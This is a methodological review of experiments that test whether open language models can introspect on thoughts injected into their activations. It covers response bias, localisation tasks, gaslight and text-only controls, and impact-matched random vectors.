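An injection into the residual stream passes through the remaining layers and can change the logits of any word, including "yes" and "no". Victor Godet found in 2025, as *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* recounts, that injections moved Mistral-22B towards "yes" by similar amounts whether he asked it about injected thoughts or asked if it believed that 1 + 1 = 3.

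Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, measured how injecting a thought shifts the logit difference between "yes" and "no" in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with 32 layers. They told the model that they might inject a thought while it read a particular sentence, then asked whether it had detected one. Without an injection, the logit difference was −3.96, so the model clearly favoured "no". After they corrected for this preference, detection accuracy was 97.3% for the strongest injections at the earliest layer. The average shift was 3.19, which would leave the logit difference at about −0.8, so the model would still have leaned towards "no" despite the high detection accuracy.

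As a control, Hahami and colleagues repeated the injections but asked factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The strongest injections at the earliest layer now shifted the answer by 3.22 logits. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999 and differed on average by 0.01 logits. From layer 8 onwards, the average injection moved answers to both kinds slightly towards "no". This model's yes/no answers therefore provided no evidence that it detected the injections, and sham trials alone would not have revealed that the injections also shifted answers to unrelated questions.

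The same explanation doesn't fit every model. If a vector triggers a "yes" only because it points in a direction that favours "yes", the opposite vector should favour "no". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a test of this on Gemma3-27B. The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model often detected and injected the difference between their vectors in both directions. Both directions triggered detection for 23.3% of the pairs, which a single "yes" direction can't explain. The injection could still have disturbed the model in a way that made it less sure of "no", whichever way the vector pointed.

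### Asking where the injection was

Hahami and colleagues also used questions that a general shift towards "yes" could not answer. They showed Llama-3.1-8B ten sentences and injected a concept into one of them. They then supplied the beginning of the model's answer, which said that it had detected a thought in sentence number…, and compared the logits of the ten numbers. The probability of each number is

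probability of sentence i = exp(logit of i) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all ten sentences

An injection that adds the same amount to all ten logits multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. An injection can affect the answer only if it changes some logits more than others.

The model picked the right sentence up to 88% of the time for injections at layer 2, compared with 10% by chance, but its accuracy fell to chance or below for injections at layers 11 to 20. In another task, the researchers injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which injection was stronger. It was right up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and did better when the strengths differed more.

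Godet (2025), in *Introspection via localization*, reported an even higher accuracy for Gemma3-27B with five sentences: 98%, where guessing would give 20%. That figure is probably an overestimate, because it comes from 50 predictions on only ten sets of sentences, at the best of the layers tested (the 18th of 62), but 49 correct answers out of 50 is still far more than luck would produce. Godet also tested a range of smaller models. Accuracy rose above chance at around one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and improved steadily with size.

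Godet suggests that models do well on this task and badly on yes/no questions because they are biased against reporting that they noticed anything. With the "yes" already written for it, the model only has to choose which sentence was disturbed. This is the same advantage forced choice gave the cautious observer B. But the list also lets the model compare a disturbed sentence with undisturbed ones, whereas a yes/no question about a single sentence requires some standard for normal processing. Good localisation therefore doesn't show that a model with less of this bias would answer the yes/no question well.

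Godet's post also claims that only introspection could produce high accuracy, which is too strong. An injection might make the model name the injected sentence in response to any question. Godet tested this by asking which sentence the model preferred, and it picked the injected one only at chance. But when a reader of *Introspection via localization* asked several models which sentence was the most abstract, they picked the injected one at least as often as when asked about injected thoughts. The vectors came from pairs of specific and general words, such as "dog" and "animal", so they may have made a sentence more abstract. A model told that one sentence contains a strange thought could then choose the sentence that reads most oddly.

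The analysis of Llama-3.1-8B supports a similar conclusion. After an injection at layer 2, all 32 attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between words) in the next layer shifted their attention most towards the injected sentence. Hahami and colleagues think the model finds the disturbance with the same general mechanisms it uses for ordinary text. The localisation test rules out a bias towards "yes", but not a tendency to pick whatever stands out.

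### A bias that depends on the prompt

Larger models can have a bias towards "yes" that plain factual questions don't reveal. Lederman and Mahowald put 20 such questions, including whether most spiders have six legs, to Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They asked each model every question 750 times while injecting the ten concepts that it had detected most often. For questions that a model answered "no" without an injection, the rate of "yes" with one mostly stayed below 1%.

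Each model had one clear exception. On 22.7% of trials, Qwen said it had a special interest in fruits, which may be related to its tendency to guess "apple". On 11.2% of trials, Llama said that snakes have eyelids.

Lederman and Mahowald then put false claims into the same kind of prompt they had used for injected thoughts. In one version, a researcher said they could give the model the sensation of having hands and would do so on half the trials. After an injection at layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen said it felt hands 29% of the time. In another version, the researcher asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Qwen always said "no" without an injection, but said "yes" on 16.3% of coherent trials with one.

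The factual questions miss this bias for at least two reasons. First, a model has learned how many legs spiders have, so when it is asked "Do most spiders have six legs?", an injection has to overcome strong evidence for "no". The model has no such evidence about whether a researcher has just done something to it. Second, the experiment's prompt says that the event will happen on half the trials, which makes "yes" a reasonable answer before the injection has any effect. A factual question asked without this introduction doesn't give the model that reason to say "yes".

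Averaged over injection strengths, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections at layer 30. If the same bias toward agreeing that produced the answers about hands also produced 29 percentage points of those detections, it would account for about half of them. The real share could be larger, because having an injected thought is a more plausible claim for a language model than having hands, or smaller, because the comparison mixes different strengths. Lederman and Mahowald point out that at the layers they selected, the rate of agreement with each false claim was below the detection rate.

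Lederman and Mahowald used a closer control that changed only whom the question was about. They injected a concept into a model while it read a transcript of a conversation between a researcher and another AI, then asked it whether someone had injected a thought into that other AI. The model had no evidence about this, but for many injection layers it said "yes" as often as it did about itself. For those layers, its "yes" answers about itself are therefore poor evidence that it detected the injection.

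At some early layers, the model claimed detection much more often when asked about itself than when asked about another AI. Lederman and Mahowald first took this gap as evidence that the model had direct access to its own state, but they lost confidence in that interpretation when they saw that the prompt about another AI was much longer. With similarly long prompts about itself, the model claimed detection at early layers about as rarely as it did for the other AI. When a short prompt asked Qwen about a separate model called "Chat", Qwen said "yes" far more often than with the long prompt about another AI, though often still less than when asked about itself.

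Some difference between self and other therefore remained, but much of the original gap came from prompt length. A control question can fail to reveal a bias because it is too short, too long or too implausible, so a low "yes" rate on one control question is weak evidence that no bias exists.

### A pull towards uncertainty

An injection can also make "yes" more likely by making the model less sure of "no". In *Introspection or entropy*, Sridharan proposed this explanation after comparing 14 open models on the question about injected thoughts and on factual questions that should get a "no". The comparison, called the logit test, uses

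score = shift on the detection question − shift on the factual questions

Each shift is the logit difference with an injection minus the logit difference without one. A model that detects injections should have a clearly positive score, because an injected thought about oceans is irrelevant to whether the Earth is flat.

The average score was 0.013, with a reported 95% confidence interval from −0.138 to 0.163. But individual models' scores ranged from −2.83 for Qwen-32B to +4.14 for Qwen-1.7B. Llama-3B scored +3.27, although Hahami and colleagues had found no such difference in the 8B version of Llama. The reported interval is too narrow for models in general, because if we treat the 14 models as a sample, the four most extreme scores alone imply a margin of error of at least 1. The average is therefore weak evidence that models in general have no advantage on the detection question, and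 it can't be applied to any particular model.

Sridharan found a better predictor of the shifts. Questions to which a model gave a confident "no" without an injection tended to move furthest towards "yes". This would happen if an injection shrank every answer towards a logit difference of zero, where "yes" and "no" are equally likely. In the simplest version of this idea, an injection removes a fixed fraction k of the original difference L, so that

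shift = −k × L

The score in the logit test is then k × (factual baseline − detection baseline). Suppose an injection halves every difference, the factual questions start at −8 and the detection question starts at −4. The factual answers rise by 4 and the detection answer by 2, so the score is −2. If the baselines are swapped, the score is +2. Two models that detect nothing can therefore get large scores with opposite signs just because they start with different degrees of confidence.

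The control question would have to start from about the same log-odds as the detection question, because the size of the shift depends on this baseline. Subtracting each question's baseline doesn't remove that dependence.

Sridharan's inversion test adds questions that normally get a "yes" to distinguish whether an injection makes the model more uncertain or biases it towards "yes". The table gives the shift that each explanation predicts.

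| Question | Push towards "yes" | Pull towards uncertainty | Detection alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Did you detect an injected thought?" (baseline "no") | towards "yes" | towards "yes" | towards "yes" |
| "Is the Earth flat?" | towards "yes" | towards "yes" | none |
| "Is the Earth round?" | towards "yes" | towards "no" | none |
| "Was this a control trial?" | towards "yes" | depends on the baseline | towards "no" |

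The results varied by model. On factual questions with an obvious "yes" answer, Qwen-8B and Gemma-27B moved strongly towards "no", as a pull towards uncertainty predicts. Qwen-235B moved towards "no" both on these questions and when asked whether the trial was a control. Without the factual questions, the second shift would look like successful detection. Gemma-1B moved towards "yes" on both kinds of question, and Mistral-123B moved towards "yes" on the factual ones.

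When Sridharan plotted all the questions by their baselines, the pattern was clearer, and confident answers in both directions moved towards zero. This is good evidence that the baseline matters, but it doesn't establish that answers move towards zero in particular. For example, if a strong injection made a model ignore the question and give every answer a logit difference of −2, confident answers would also move the most.

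Other results don't fit the simple version of the idea. Llama-3.1-8B started at −3.96, yet injections at most layers pushed it slightly further towards "no". Lederman and Mahowald found that injections mostly left the ratio of "yes" to "no" in Qwen's intermediate-layer predictions at or below its normal value on plain "no" questions. This finding and Sridharan's results for Qwen-235B on questions that normally get a "yes" look more like a lean towards "no" than a pull towards uncertainty, although the two studies measured different stages of processing.

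### Why counting answers can mislead

Lindsey found that injections did not make Claude say "yes" more often to unrelated questions. Sridharan objects that the model's preference for "yes" could still have shifted a lot without producing many extra "yes" answers. The table shows how an injection that adds 3 to the log-odds of "yes" affects the answers to two questions with different baselines.

| Log-odds before injection | "Yes" before | "Yes" after |
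|---:|---:|---:|
| −8 | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| −1 | 27% | 88% |

Suppose "Is the Earth flat?" starts at −8 and the detection question starts at −1. An experimenter who collects 100 answers to each will probably see at most one or two "yes" answers to the factual question, but about 88 to the detection question. The experimenter might conclude that the injection affects only reports of detection, even though it moved both questions by the same amount.

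Log-odds solve this problem for a shift of constant size, but they can mislead in the opposite direction if injections pull answers towards uncertainty. Suppose an injection halves both baseline log-odds instead of adding 3. The factual question moves from −8 to −4 and the detection question from −1 to −0.5, so the factual question seems far more affected. But its probability rises only from 0.03% to 1.8%, while that of the detection question rises from 27% to 38%. Neither measure is neutral unless the two questions start from similar baselines, so a study that reports only one measure should at least report the baselines.

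### A habit of answering "no"

A model with a strong bias toward answering "no" can detect an injection and still answer "no". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces such a bias inside Gemma3-27B. The researchers used a separately trained network to break the model's activity into features, which are patterns they could turn up or down one at a time. Some features in the later layers, which they call gates, promote the answer "no". The gates are most active without an injection, and injections in either direction along the same line tend to reduce their activity.

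Hundreds of thousands of features in earlier layers help suppress the gates, each contributing only weak evidence. Some respond to particular concepts, such as geological terms after an injection of "granite", and others to more general patterns.

Returning the gates to their normal activity after an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Setting them to their suppressed level when there was no injection made the model claim to detect one on up to 25.1% of trials. The 200 features that most strongly promoted "yes" had no such effect. In this model, a "yes" seems to depend mainly on suppressing the gates, which otherwise promote "no".

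Gate features could also link detection to the pull towards uncertainty. Many of them respond to text around negative answers of any kind. If the same features help the model answer "no" when asked whether the Earth is flat, an injection that suppresses them would also weaken factual "no" answers. Their suppression would then not be specific evidence of detection.

The gate pattern is much weaker in the base version of Gemma3-27B, so post-training appears to have developed it. To find out which kind of training matters, the researchers tested OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model with published versions from successive training stages. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, OLMo still often claimed detections without an injection, and injecting a concept at the tested setting lowered the rate of these claims by 11.5 percentage points. The next stage, direct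 preference optimisation, trains a model to favour the better of two answers. This was the first stage after which OLMo had almost no false alarms and claimed detections more often with an injection than without one.

In further experiments, shuffling which answer counted as better removed the advantage, and reversing the preferences made the model less likely to say it detected an injection when there was one. The advantage did not depend on any particular subject in the training data. It therefore seems to come from comparing answers rather than from explicit lessons about injected thoughts.

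Removing the refusal direction raised detection far more than false alarms but left the gates in place, so the gates are not simply the refusal habit. A small vector trained to improve reports also greatly increased detection of concepts outside its training data, without adding false alarms. The researchers think the vector mainly made the model more assertive. But they had trained the vector on correct "yes" and "no" reports, so it may also have improved how the model used the evidence.

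The default also depends on the role the model is playing. In its usual assistant role, Gemma3-27B made no false alarms, but when the prompt was a story or a conversation between characters called Alice and Bob, it claimed to detect injections when there were none. Requiring a fixed "Detection: Yes/No" format suppressed detection in Gemma3-27B but not in Qwen3-235B. A strict format chosen to make grading easier may therefore cause a null result.

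The Qwen model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested denied injections by default, although its predictions at earlier layers had shifted towards "yes". Their post *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)* adds that an accurate explanation in the prompt strengthened this shift, but vague texts and poetic ones about resonance and echoes had similar effects. This suggests that the texts did not work only by teaching the model facts about its own mechanism.

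A greater willingness to say "yes" can't be the whole explanation either. Injection raised the log-odds of "yes" by about 0.4 when the prompt only described the experiment, and by about 4.4 when Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added the document about introspection. If the document had only raised the log-odds of "yes" by a fixed amount, with or without the injection, the injection's effect would have stayed at about 0.4. The document must also have strengthened the injection's influence on the answer, though this doesn't show that the model detected the injection.

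A researcher can expose a default "no" by comparing log-odds or predictions at earlier layers between injection and sham trials. Lederman and Mahowald did this for trials on which their models denied an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as on sham trials, but it fell near the final layer. The ratio did not rise comparably for plain factual questions. A written "no" from these models is therefore weak evidence that the injection had no effect on the answer.

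### Constant answers and perfect scores

Comparing hits with false alarms cannot separate sensitivity from bias when either rate is stuck at 0% or 100%. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* provides examples from six Gemma and Llama models. The researchers gave a model either a complete pair of words to copy or the first word of a pair to complete with a word of its own. They then asked the model whether the second word was external (supplied by the user) or internal (made up by the model).

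In their first experiment, the models identified all their own words correctly. The words were still in the visible conversation, so a model could simply look them up. If we count "internal" answers to these words as hits, the hit rate H is fixed at nearly 1, and the formulas for d' and c give

c = d' ÷ 2 − z(H)

Since z(H) is constant, c and d' depend only on the false-alarm rate, and both rise as it falls. A model that calls fewer external words "internal" will therefore get a higher d' whether it has become better at telling the sources apart or just more reluctant to answer "internal". For this reason, the researchers treat d' in this experiment as a measure of caution.

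In one condition, for example, Gemma 3 12B called all of its own words "internal", but also 52% of external words. Its answers therefore separate the two sources to some extent, but d' can't be used to measure how well, because its value here depends on the number of words tested. With 144 words of each kind and the log-linear correction, d' is about 2.65. With ten times as many words and the same behaviour, it would be about 3.3.

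The second experiment delayed the question about the source until the model had processed a whole block of words. Without feedback, one version of Gemma 3 27B called all its own words "external" in 376 of 400 runs. A model that always answers "external" gets every external word right, so high accuracy on those words alone doesn't show that it can tell the sources apart. On average, the six models were right about 76% of external words and 38% of internal ones, but most had a d' close to zero.

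Such a constant answer can mean that a model has no information about the source, or that its evidence never passes the cutoff. The written answers look the same in both cases, though confidence or log-odds may still differ between trials. A researcher can try to move the answers away from 0% and 100% by making the task harder or easier, or with a prompt that changes the default. Running more trials under the same conditions won't help if the model keeps giving the same answer.

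When the researchers told Gemma 3 12B whether its answers were right, its d' fell to −0.95 in the shorter runs. It had begun to call internal words "external" and external words "internal" more often than chance. Its answers still carried information, like those of the liar who reverses every answer about a light. Averaging its d' with that of a model at +0.95 would give zero and hide the information in both models' answers.

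### Preferences for a position or a word

Even in forced choice, a model may prefer the first option or a particular number. Hahami and colleagues controlled for this by moving the injection through all ten sentences while keeping the text the same. If a model's answers don't depend on where the injection is, its accuracy over the ten positions must average exactly 10%. For example, a model that always answers "1" is right at only one of the ten positions. Any other fixed set of preferences gives the same average, because the probabilities of the ten answers add up to 1.

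Moving the injection between sentences prevents a preference for one number from faking a result, but the preference can still hide one. Suppose that, in a task with ten sentences, a model favours "1" by 3 logits over the other numbers, which it favours equally. If an injection adds 2 logits to the correct number, the model will still answer "1" every time and score 10%, although every injection moved its logits in the right direction. Subtracting the logits measured without an injection would reveal the effect. Hahami and colleagues made this correction when they compared two injection strengths, and they also swapped the strengths between the sentences. In their ten-sentence task, they took the number with the highest logit as the answer, so the accuracy may understate how much information the model had.

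The order of the options can even affect how accurately a model copies a supplied word, which is a different part of the task. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* reversed the order of "external" and "internal" on some trials. In its first experiment, the odds of a copying error were 1.4 times as high in one order as in the other. Balancing the order prevents this effect from favouring one source, but it doesn't remove the copying errors.

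Preferences for particular words also affect yes/no questions. A model can split the probability of "yes" among several spellings, such as "Yes" and "YES", and an injection might change the spelling without changing the answer. Lederman and Mahowald therefore added up the probabilities of different spellings and, for Qwen, included Chinese equivalents.

Reversing the question can separate a preference for the word "yes" from a belief that a concept was injected, if the model understands the reversed version. When Sridharan asked Qwen-14B whether it was in a control trial without an injection, injecting a concept made it more inclined to say "yes". The model may have failed to detect the injection, preferred "yes", or been confused by the term "control trial".

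## Is the model reporting its state, or only a disturbance, the prompt or its own text?

Even without response bias, a self-report may not come from the state it describes. A model that reports an injected thought may have detected only that something disturbed its processing. It could also have taken the answer from the prompt, or from its own earlier text, which the injection had changed. An experimenter can test for these alternatives by delivering the same concept in another way, or by asking the same question of a reader who sees the text but not the activations.

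### The same concept, delivered through the prompt

In Lindsey's experiment, the model's state was unusual on exactly the trials where he changed its activations. A model that detected only that something was odd could therefore score as well as one that detected the injection itself. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added "gaslight" trials, in which they left the activations alone. They instead preceded the usual instructions with a long passage that told the model it was obsessed with a concept, such as sushi, and had to mention it in every reply.

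They first allowed only two answers, injection or no injection. The table shows how often three of their five models answered "injection".

| Model | Nothing done | Concept injected | Gaslight passage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma had no false alarms on ordinary sham trials, but it reported an injection after the gaslight passage more than four times as often as after a real injection. If we treat gaslight trials as noise, its d' is about −1.2. The other two, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, showed Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections, but they also often reported an injection after the gaslight passage.

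The passage may have been a stronger cue than the vector. "Injection" is also ambiguous, since a passage ordering a model to think constantly about sushi does, in a sense, put a thought into its mind. The model had no way to answer that the thought came from the prompt.

Singh and colleagues dealt with the ambiguity in a version with three answers. They told the model that they would inject a thought on a third of trials, manipulate the prompt on another third and do nothing on the rest. With the main wording, Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance and favoured "injection", while Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. With a second wording, Llama-3.1-70B gave these answers:

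| What the researchers did | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" | "Nothing" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 11.7% | 22.3% | 66.1% |
| Injected a concept | 40.2% | 37.6% | 21.5% |
| Added the gaslight passage | 17.3% | 27.7% | 55.0% |

Singh and colleagues count this as a failure because, after an injection, the model chose the two kinds of interference about equally often. But it answered "injection" more than twice as often after an injection as after the passage, so its answers carried some information about where the interference came from. The table can't show whether the model recognised the source or the injected vector just made that answer more likely.

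In the last row, the model usually answered that nothing had happened, even though the passage was in plain view and a careful reader could have identified it without introspection. Some of the failure may therefore come from poor understanding of the task. Singh and colleagues conclude only that success with two answers is not evidence of introspection, not that these models lack it.

### Is noticing an anomaly a way of monitoring a state?

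Singh and colleagues also argue that even a perfect score would not show that a model monitors its own states. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations become unusually large could detect injections reliably, but it would only be reacting to their size. They want evidence of a second-order process, in which one part of the model represents something about another part. They compare this to computer programs, which all use the values in memory, though only some can also obtain a description of those values and act on it.

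The rule's output tracks a state under the definition used here, so this disagreement is about what else a report needs to count as introspection. The gaslight trials help with the narrower question of which state the answer tracks. In Gemma's answers, "injection" seems to have meant something closer to "this is odd".

In a footnote, Singh and colleagues concede that failing to identify the source of a signal doesn't disprove monitoring. A person with a tune in her head may know which tune it is without knowing whether she heard it in a shop or remembered it. Identifying the source doesn't prove monitoring either. If injections leave a characteristic mark, a model could learn to name the source from that mark alone, without representing its own state.

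Their appendix makes the gaslight result even more ambiguous. They suggest there that a genuine representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality, and a model that flags both injections and strange prompts meets that requirement. To show that the model monitors abnormality, an experimenter would also need evidence that it uses the signal elsewhere, for example by hedging its answers, and would have to separate the abnormality from its by-products. If the suspected by-product is large activations, the experimenter would need trials with large activations but no intervention, and trials with interventions that don't change the size of the activations.

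### What an outside reader could already tell

Singh and colleagues call their other requirement privileged access, meaning that a report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone doesn't reveal. An injection meets this requirement at first, because the prompt is the same with and without it. But once the model has written something under the vector's influence, its own text may reveal the concept.

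In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) injected a vector for a topic, such as the ocean or bread, while Llama-3.1-8B wrote an answer, then made the model choose between that topic and another. At the higher strengths, it chose the injected topic 88% to 97% of the time. The range was the same when Ferrara kept the text but removed the vector, because the model's answers had been about the injected topic.

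The second condition uses a text-only observer, which gets the visible text and the same question but not the altered activations. The model has to do better than this observer, which serves the same purpose as the outside observers in Nisbett and Wilson's studies.

The observer has to be similar to the model, or the comparison may be unfair. A very different observer could be worse than the model at predicting the model's behaviour just because the observer processes the question differently. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* therefore compares 21 open models with one another, including versions of OLMo that differ only in the random numbers used to start their training.

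For pairs of sentences that differ in grammar, the researchers first measured which sentence each model found more probable:

direct preference = ln P(sentence 1) − ln P(sentence 2)

They then asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable. If a model can consult its own probabilities, its stated preferences should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a near-identical model, but they did not. The more similar two models were, the better one model's statements predicted the other's probabilities, but a model had no further advantage in predicting its own. The test used 294 sentence pairs on which some models disagreed, because a model can't show special knowledge of an answer that every model gives.

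Song and colleagues proposed a stricter standard in a later 2025 paper, which Singh and colleagues summarise. A self-report should be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. A model therefore gets no credit for working out from its own text what another reader could work out with no more computation.

Singh and colleagues applied a similar test to an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, in which models saw sentences about everyday actions with labels computed from the models' own activations, and then predicted the labels of new sentences. The models did well, but they could have done so from the text alone, without knowing their activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the representations of individual words, before the network had combined them, did as well or better. When Singh and colleagues computed the labels from an activation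 direction unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label. This drop is weaker evidence that the models had no access to their activations at all, because an arbitrary direction may just be hard to learn from examples.

Even if a model predicts its own answers better than an outside reader does, it may not be monitoring its states. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own answers, and these models outperformed other models trained on the same facts. The researchers noted that a model could do this by working out the answer it would give and then reading off the property. That calculation is private, but it doesn't require the model to represent any of its states.

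### Matching the damage instead of the length

Comparison with a text-only observer can't rule out that a model has noticed only a disturbance, because the observer's own activations are undisturbed. To rule that out, an experimenter needs a different perturbation that disturbs the model just as much, usually a random vector of the same length as the concept vector.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, an earlier study by Ferrara, argues that equal length is not enough. Suppose that a model's activations have 4,000 dimensions and that its later layers respond to only 50 of them. A concept vector may lie entirely within those 50. A random vector spreads its length over all 4,000, so the part that the later layers respond to is on average only

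√(50 ÷ 4,000) ≈ 11%

as long. The concept vector would then disturb the model about nine times as much. A model that says "yes" whenever the disturbance is large enough would say "yes" to the concept and "no" to the random vector, and would seem to have recognised the concept.

An impact-matched control is a random vector, lengthened or shortened until it changes the output as much as the real intervention does. Ferrara measured this change by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without the intervention. The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

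How much this matters depends on the vector. Lindsey's random vectors had to be much stronger than his concept vectors to have any effect. In Ferrara's later study of a pain vector, the matched random vectors were between 0.94 and 1.31 times as long as the pain vector, so equal length would have been a fair approximation. Two disturbances with equal divergence can still change the probabilities of different words, but matching the divergence removes the most obvious reason the random vector is easier to miss.

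### What an AUROC of 0.5007 rules out

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* tested eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. While a model read an ordinary test question, Ferrara zeroed, rescaled or replaced part of its activations, then asked the model whether its computation had changed. These interventions represented no concept, so the study can test detection but not identification. Ferrara compared each intervention with a sham trial, a random vector and a text-only observer.

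The main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen intervention trial scores higher than a randomly chosen sham trial, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5. For yes/no answers, it reduces to

AUROC = ½ + ½ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

Over 11,216 pairs of intervention and sham trials, the models reported a change about 0.14 percentage points more often in the intervention trials (AUROC 0.5007).

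With so many trials, an ordinary significance test can detect an effect too small to matter, and the interval around this result did exclude chance. Ferrara therefore used an equivalence test, which asks how large an effect the data still allow. The smallest margin that the data support is

margin = (AUROC − 0.5) + z × standard error

where z depends on how certain one wants to be. At a very strict level (p < 0.0001), the advantage over chance was below 0.15 percentage points, which means a true AUROC below 0.5015.

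That result tightly bounds what the answers reveal, but not how sensitive the models are. All of these pairs came from two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In a smaller comparison, Qwen always answered that nothing had changed, while Mistral reported a change on 95% of intervention trials and 90% of sham trials. Nearly constant answers give an AUROC close to 0.5 and a narrow interval, however much information about the intervention is present inside the model.

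The invented observers A and B both had a d' of 2, and B said "yes" only when the evidence exceeded 3. An equally sensitive observer who said "yes" only when it exceeded 5 would do so for 0.13% of the lights and almost none of the blanks, so the AUROC of those answers would be 0.5007, barely above the chance level of 0.5.

The bound also covers only random variation between trials. The models gave unreadable answers more often after an intervention than after a sham, and the main analysis excluded pairs containing one. Scoring those answers as no evidence of a change lowers the pooled d' from 0.004 to −0.122, a shift far larger than the uncertainty in the original estimate.

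One model, GLM-4-9B, reported a change on 4 of 88 sham trials (5%) and 6 of 90 intervention trials (7%), but on 38% of trials with a random vector. Its d' for random vectors against shams is about 1.4. The study asked no unrelated yes/no questions, so we can't rule out that the random vectors just made the model more likely to say "yes". Still, the summary that no model could tell whether its computation had been altered applies to the chosen interventions, not to every alteration in the experiment.

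Qwen2.5-7B answered "no change" on all 94 readable intervention trials and all 96 readable sham trials, but its stated confidence averaged 62% after an intervention and 86% after a sham. Confidence separated the two kinds of trial with an AUROC of 0.647, which corresponds to a d' of about 0.5 if the evidence follows bell curves with equal spread.

We would expect this from a respondent with some evidence and a very strict criterion. However, this estimate was the largest of eight, and Ferrara did not correct for having chosen it. An intervention might also make the model less confident about everything, as Sridharan's idea of a pull towards uncertainty suggests. An experimenter could check this by asking the model how confident it is about an unrelated fact.

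The other controls were incomplete. Ferrara matched the random vector's impact closely for Qwen2.5-7B, but for Mistral-7B the random vector disturbed the output about 40% more than the intervention did, and the remaining six models received random vectors matched only in length. Ferrara planned to use the best of three observers but ran only the weakest, an untouched copy of the same model, and acknowledges that a positive result would not have been credible without a stronger one. In the main experiment, the model answered before writing any other text, so the observer received only the test question.

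### Pain, with sadness and fear as foils

Ferrara's second study used a state with content, so it could also test whether the models could identify it. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had reported a direction in open models that separates descriptions of pain from matched descriptions of sadness, fear and other unpleasant states. Ferrara added this direction, the pain vector, to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B while the models read a neutral task and wrote an answer. Ferrara also tested both Qwen models with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to stop them from denying feelings.

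Sadness and fear served as foils. Sadness is fairly close to pain, with a cosine of 0.44 in Llama and 0.51 in Qwen2.5-7B. By the simple formula for the mismatch gap, about half of the full effect should remain with a foil this close, so the effect would be harder to detect but still could be.

After the task, Ferrara asked in a new message whether anything had changed and offered five options: pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, and nothing. The model answered twice, rereading the same conversation each time. For the state report, Ferrara applied the vector again over the task and the model's task answer. For the text-only report, there was no vector. The text was identical, so only the activations could make the two reports differ. Ferrara kept the vector off during the question and the report, which prevented concept leakage.

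For the two smaller models, including the adapted Qwen, there were 108 combinations of model, wording, strength and emotion, with 120 trials in each. In 106 of them, the state report never named the injected emotion on a trial where the text-only report didn't. In each of the other two, this happened once. Zero out of 120 trials means the true rate is probably below 2.5%.

Llama named pain in 4 of 120 trials under one wording at the highest strength, but it also named it in 3 of those 120 trials from the text alone. The smaller models never named injected pain in any other combination, and the 32-billion-parameter model never named it in 2,880 trials.

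Without its adapter, that larger model answered "nothing changed" in all 17,640 reports, which could again mean only that it had a strict criterion for saying that something happened. Ferrara addressed this problem in the smaller models by making them choose between options such as pain and sadness, without "nothing" as an option. Restoring the state never moved these choices significantly towards pain. In the adapted Qwen at the highest strength, it lowered the rate of choosing pain over fear from 59% to 46%. A strict criterion can't explain that result.

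The models may have failed to report pain partly because "pain" isn't the name they would give the state. When Ferrara had Llama complete neutral prompts ending in "I feel:", none of the 160 completions contained a word for physical pain. With the pain vector at a moderate strength, 9 of 10 completions contained words such as "guilty" or "worthless", though in 5 of the 9 these came from lists of options that the model had written itself. The vector may therefore make a model more self-critical than pained. But a poor label can't explain why the models also failed to report that anything had changed. The state report indicated a change significantly more often than the text-only report in only one of the 108 combinations, where Llama reported a change in 8 additional trials out of 120.

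### Asking while the vector is still active

A model might be able to report a state only while it is in that state, so in a further experiment Ferrara kept the vector on during the question and the answer. This allows concept leakage again, so Ferrara added two more controls. In the external control, the same steered model judged the emotional tone of a neutral passage presented as someone else's. In the reader control, an unsteered model judged the steered model's answer to the task. The table shows how often each of them named pain at the higher of the two strengths.

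| Model | Steered model, about itself | Steered model, about the neutral passage | Unsteered reader |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.8% | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.1% | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with adapter | 2.2% | 0% | 79.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.2% | 6.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B with adapter | 3.9% | 5.0% | 15.0% |

Llama named pain about itself 37.8% of the time, but it named pain just as often about a neutral passage, so the vector seems to have affected its judgment of whatever it was asked about. Without this external control, the 37.8% would have looked like a success. Only the adapted Qwen2.5-7B named pain significantly more often about itself than about the passage, and the difference was only 2.2 percentage points.

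The reader did better than the Qwen models did when reporting on themselves. It found pain in 15% to 79% of the steered answers, depending on the model. But when the models reported on themselves from the same kind of text with no vector, they named pain in only 5 of 1,800 trials at this strength. How hard a text-only observer is to beat therefore depends greatly on whether it is asked "How do you feel?" or "What is the tone of this passage?". A self-report that beats only an observer asked the first question may still be less informative than the text.

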